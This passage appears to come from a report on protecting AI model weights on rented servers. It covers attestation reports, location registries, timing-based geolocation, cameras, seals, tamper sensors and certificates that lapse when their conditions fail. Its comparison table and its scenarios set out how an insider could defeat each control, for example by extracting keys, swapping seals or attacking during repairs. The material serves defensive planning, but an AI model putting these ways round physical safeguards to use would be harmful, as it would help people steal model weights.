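| Chip identity | A number unique to the processor | That it is on the list of rented processors and is not blank |
| Host data | Up to 32 bytes supplied by the hypervisor | Nothing, unless the laboratory trusts the operator's software |
| Signature | A signature that traces back to AMD | That it is valid and AMD has not revoked the key |

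Besides preventing replay, the report data field can also stop an attacker from presenting a genuine report from one machine and collecting a model's weights on another. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the protected environment generates a fresh pair of keys when it starts and puts the public key in this field of its report. The model's owner then encrypts the weights so that only the matching private key, which never leaves the environment, can decrypt them.

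The measurement changes when the laboratory updates its own program. When the operator installs AMD's fix for a flaw in the processor's firmware, the firmware version numbers change but the measurement does not, so a laboratory that checks only the measurement would keep sending weights to a processor with a known flaw. Bicakci notes that the strength of the evidence also depends on how current the list of approved software is, so someone must remove a version as soon as it proves faulty.

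Operators can configure AMD processors to leave the chip identity blank in attestation reports, which some may prefer for privacy. The laboratory cannot use such a report to tell its rented processors from any other genuine AMD chip, so it should refuse it.

The report contains no timestamp, so the laboratory can tell that it is fresh only from its nonce. It also omits the address, the name of the building, whether the server's lid is open and how many people are in the room. A second report from the accelerator adds its model, firmware and identity, but has the same omissions. If someone has extracted an attestation key, every field in the table can be false.

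Checking reports from two makers' chips would not solve this for model weights. Schnabl and colleagues point out that running the same audit on several types of hardware improves integrity, because people can choose which result to trust. But it harms confidentiality, because every type holds the secret and breaking any one of them can leak it.

### Tying a chip to a building

The name Proof of Cloud covers two related ideas, one of which is a registry of processors and their locations. Inspectors read the identities of the processors at a site and sign entries that link each one to its data centre. A customer can then look up the chip identity in an attestation report and see where that processor was at its last inspection.

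The other idea, called data center execution assurance, needs no visit by an inspector. Cloud companies often hold certificates for the TPMs in their own servers. The customer requests one report from the processor and another from the TPM, then checks that both come from the same server by comparing their records of how the machine started. The customer must trust the cloud company to issue certificates honestly but need not trust it with their data.

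Both ideas would stop someone from running a genuine processor at home and presenting it as part of a data centre, but they do little against the operator's technician, because the server the technician wants to attack is already in the right building. With a smaller operator, the second idea also relies on certificates from the company whose staff the AI laboratory is worried about.

A registry entry proves who signed it, but whether it is true depends on what that person saw. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limit for programs that fetch facts from the internet. Such a program can prove that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that the report was accurate.

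Location can also be measured. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss chips that would answer signed challenges from servers in known places, so that the response time limits how far away the chip can be. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways. For a reply after time *t*, the greatest possible distance is:

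distance ≤ 200 km/ms × *t* / 2

A reply within half a millisecond puts the chip within 50 kilometres of the computer that requested it. If a thief took the server to a flat five kilometres away, the reply would take only 0.05 milliseconds longer, which ordinary variation in the network or the chip's signing time could hide. The method suits a treaty inspector who wants to know whether chips have left a country. It reveals only a rough location, which Scher and Thiergart consider an advantage. They name the chip's private key as the main security issue, since anyone who extracts it can fake the location.

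Their low-technology alternative is to send inspectors to count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Governments could do this at once, though they would need access to the buildings. For the rented servers, a camera on the cabinets is more useful than the location checks because it records who opened a door. If the technician can delete footage or point the camera at the floor, the laboratory needs its own copy of the footage, sent out of the building as it is recorded.

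Seals are the cheapest evidence that someone has opened a server. If an inspector checks them once a week, a DDRop board could be in place for almost seven days before anyone noticed. An insider with access to spare seals could also replace a broken one, unless someone outside the operator receives the seal numbers.

Sensors can shorten the delay in detecting tampering to seconds. Many servers already have a switch that registers an open lid, but it reports to the baseboard management controller, which the operator's administrators control. A better design would use a separate battery-powered sensor that sends the laboratory a signed message every minute. The key service would stop releasing keys to a server whose messages stopped or reported an open lid. An insider might still go in through a panel that has no sensor, or wait for a scheduled repair, when everyone expects the alarm.

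Stopping the key service does not remove weights that a server has already decrypted. To protect those, the sensor would also have to cut the server's power. Scher and Thiergart describe a more drastic design that attaches a secure processor to each AI chip, in an enclosure that could destroy the chip if it detected tampering. In 2024 they thought engineers could probably design and test one version of this processor in under two years and fit it to existing chips. Data-centre operators would have reason to resist an enclosure that destroys an expensive accelerator after a false alarm, and erasing keys would give much of the same protection at less cost.

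| Method | What it is evidence of | Who or what the customer must trust | How an insider could defeat it in principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry of chip identities | The processor was at the site on the inspection date | The inspectors, the registry's signing keys, and the operator to report moves | Attack the server where it stands |
| Data center execution assurance | The processor is in a server that the provider has certified | The provider's certificates | Attack the server where it stands, or have the provider certify a machine elsewhere |
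| Response time | The chip is within a certain distance | The chip's private key and the timing servers | Stay nearby, or use a copied key |
| Cameras | Who approached and opened the cabinet | Whoever controls the recorder | Interfere with the recording, or attack during a genuine repair |
| Numbered seals | Nobody has opened the server since it was sealed | Whoever issues and checks the seals | Obtain a replacement seal, or finish before the next check |
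| Lid sensors | Whether the server is open now | The sensor, its key and the person who answers the alarm | Avoid the sensor, or attack during a genuine repair |

Using several methods together helps only if different people control them. Suppose the camera, the seal and the sensor each fail to catch a thief one time in ten. If those failures are independent, the thief has a one in a thousand chance of getting past all three. But an administrator who looks after the recorder, the spare seals and the alarm system may be able to defeat them all.

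### Findings that lapse when their conditions fail

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each finding list its assumptions and the conditions under which it remains valid, and that it lapse automatically when an important one fails.

How often something is checked would depend on how quickly it changes. Auditors would periodically examine slow-changing matters, such as governance and safety culture, in depth. A new model release or a serious incident would trigger a review. Automated tools would monitor whatever changes quickly, such as a system's settings.

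FIPS already has a small version of this in the rule for bound modules, where a certificate loses its active status because something it relies on has lost its own. The AI laboratory could write similar conditions for its claim about the technician:

- Every server reports firmware at or above the minimum version. The laboratory checks this hourly through attestation.
- Nobody opens a server without a work order and a second person from a different employer. The sensors and cameras check this continuously.
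- No published attack would let one person compromise a server during an accompanied repair. Someone at the laboratory reads new research each week.
- Everyone with a cabinet key has passed the operator's vetting. The assessor compares the lists every three months.

A certificate that is valid only while stated conditions hold is more useful than one with a fixed expiry date, which may be too late for a firmware flaw and needlessly early for a wall. However, the operator will usually be the first to know that a condition has failed, and may lose money by reporting it. The laboratory can reduce this problem by collecting the evidence directly. An operator might also delay a security update to avoid triggering a review, which the laboratory can discourage by treating an overdue update as a failed condition.

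The conditions also have to be specific enough that people can tell when they are no longer met. "The operator maintains appropriate security" is so vague that it could remain true on paper through almost any theft. If the conditions are too strict, however, the certified claim will lapse so often that customers will learn to ignore the warnings.

At a frontier AI company, the full proposal would need the kind of continuous monitoring found only at AAL-3 and above. The four conditions above need much less monitoring because they concern 50 servers and a handful of people.

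### Three events at the rented servers

Suppose the laboratory accepts the site on day 0. An accelerator fails on day 40, AMD releases a firmware fix on day 95, and researchers publish a new memory attack on day 140. The schemes set no deadlines for a customer in this position, but the times in the table are reasonable starting points for the contract.

| Event | At once | Within a day | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
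| Day 40: accelerator replaced | Shut the server down and block its key | Inspect, reseal and attest before the server gets the key again | The assessor checks a sample of repairs at the next visit |
| Day 95: firmware fix | Find out whether the flaw affects any claim | Test the fix on one server; restrict access to the others | Update all servers within 7 days, then refuse old firmware |
| Day 140: memory attack published | Stop all maintenance on the servers | Suspend the claim if the attack fits it; check seals and recordings | Open all 50 servers within 3 days; retest within 30 |

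Accelerator failures are routine, and most of the risk comes from opening the server to replace the failed part. A second person should therefore watch the whole repair and compare the memory slots with the photographs from the first inspection, even though the repair doesn't involve those slots. The same person then checks the new accelerator's serial number against the delivery record and fits a new numbered seal.

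The laboratory then removes the old accelerator's identity from its approved list and adds the new one. Otherwise, someone could use the discarded part in another machine if it still works. If the replacement is a different hardware version, the FIPS certificate may not cover it. The server gets its key back only after both the processor and the accelerator pass attestation. The assessor does not need to return for each repair, which would be impractical at 20 a year.

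Suppose the firmware released on day 95 fixes a flaw that lets a host administrator read protected memory, as Fabricked did. The technician has an administrator's account, so the technician claim doesn't hold on any server that lacks the fix. Until the operator has updated a server, nobody should log in alone as its administrator. The laboratory can confirm each update from the version numbers in the attestation report, and after seven days its key service should refuse any server with older firmware.

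The new firmware may have no certificate for a year or more, but an operator that kept the old version to preserve its certificate would be running firmware with a known flaw. The laboratory should accept the fix, record the date the certificate stopped applying, and ask the vendor every three months about progress on revalidation. It should also ask whether the flaw could have exposed the processor's signing secrets. If it could, the update is not enough, and the laboratory should remove that processor from its approved list.

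On day 140 nothing at the site has changed, every certificate is still Active, and every attestation report still passes, so the laboratory has to notice the publication itself and compare the attack with its three claims. If the attack needs someone to touch the server, the claim about remote attackers remains valid. If one person could carry it out in a few minutes during a repair, the claim about the technician is suspended the same day, even if the vendor has announced that physical attacks are outside its threat model.

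The laboratory must then also check whether someone has already used the attack. Researchers usually tell the maker about a flaw months before they publish it, as they did with Fabricked, and other people may have found the same attack independently. The inspectors should therefore reopen all 50 servers and review the camera recordings and seal numbers for every visit since day 0. If they find an unauthorized board, the laboratory should assume that someone has copied the weights.

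If they find nothing, the assessor still has to test the new attack under the site's normal operating procedures. The tester would repeat the insider exercise with the published board, this time with a second person watching. If the second person stops every attempt, the laboratory can restore the claim for accompanied repairs. If the tester can fit the board while the second person is looking at the accelerator, the claim stays suspended until the operator can lock the memory slots behind a separate cover.
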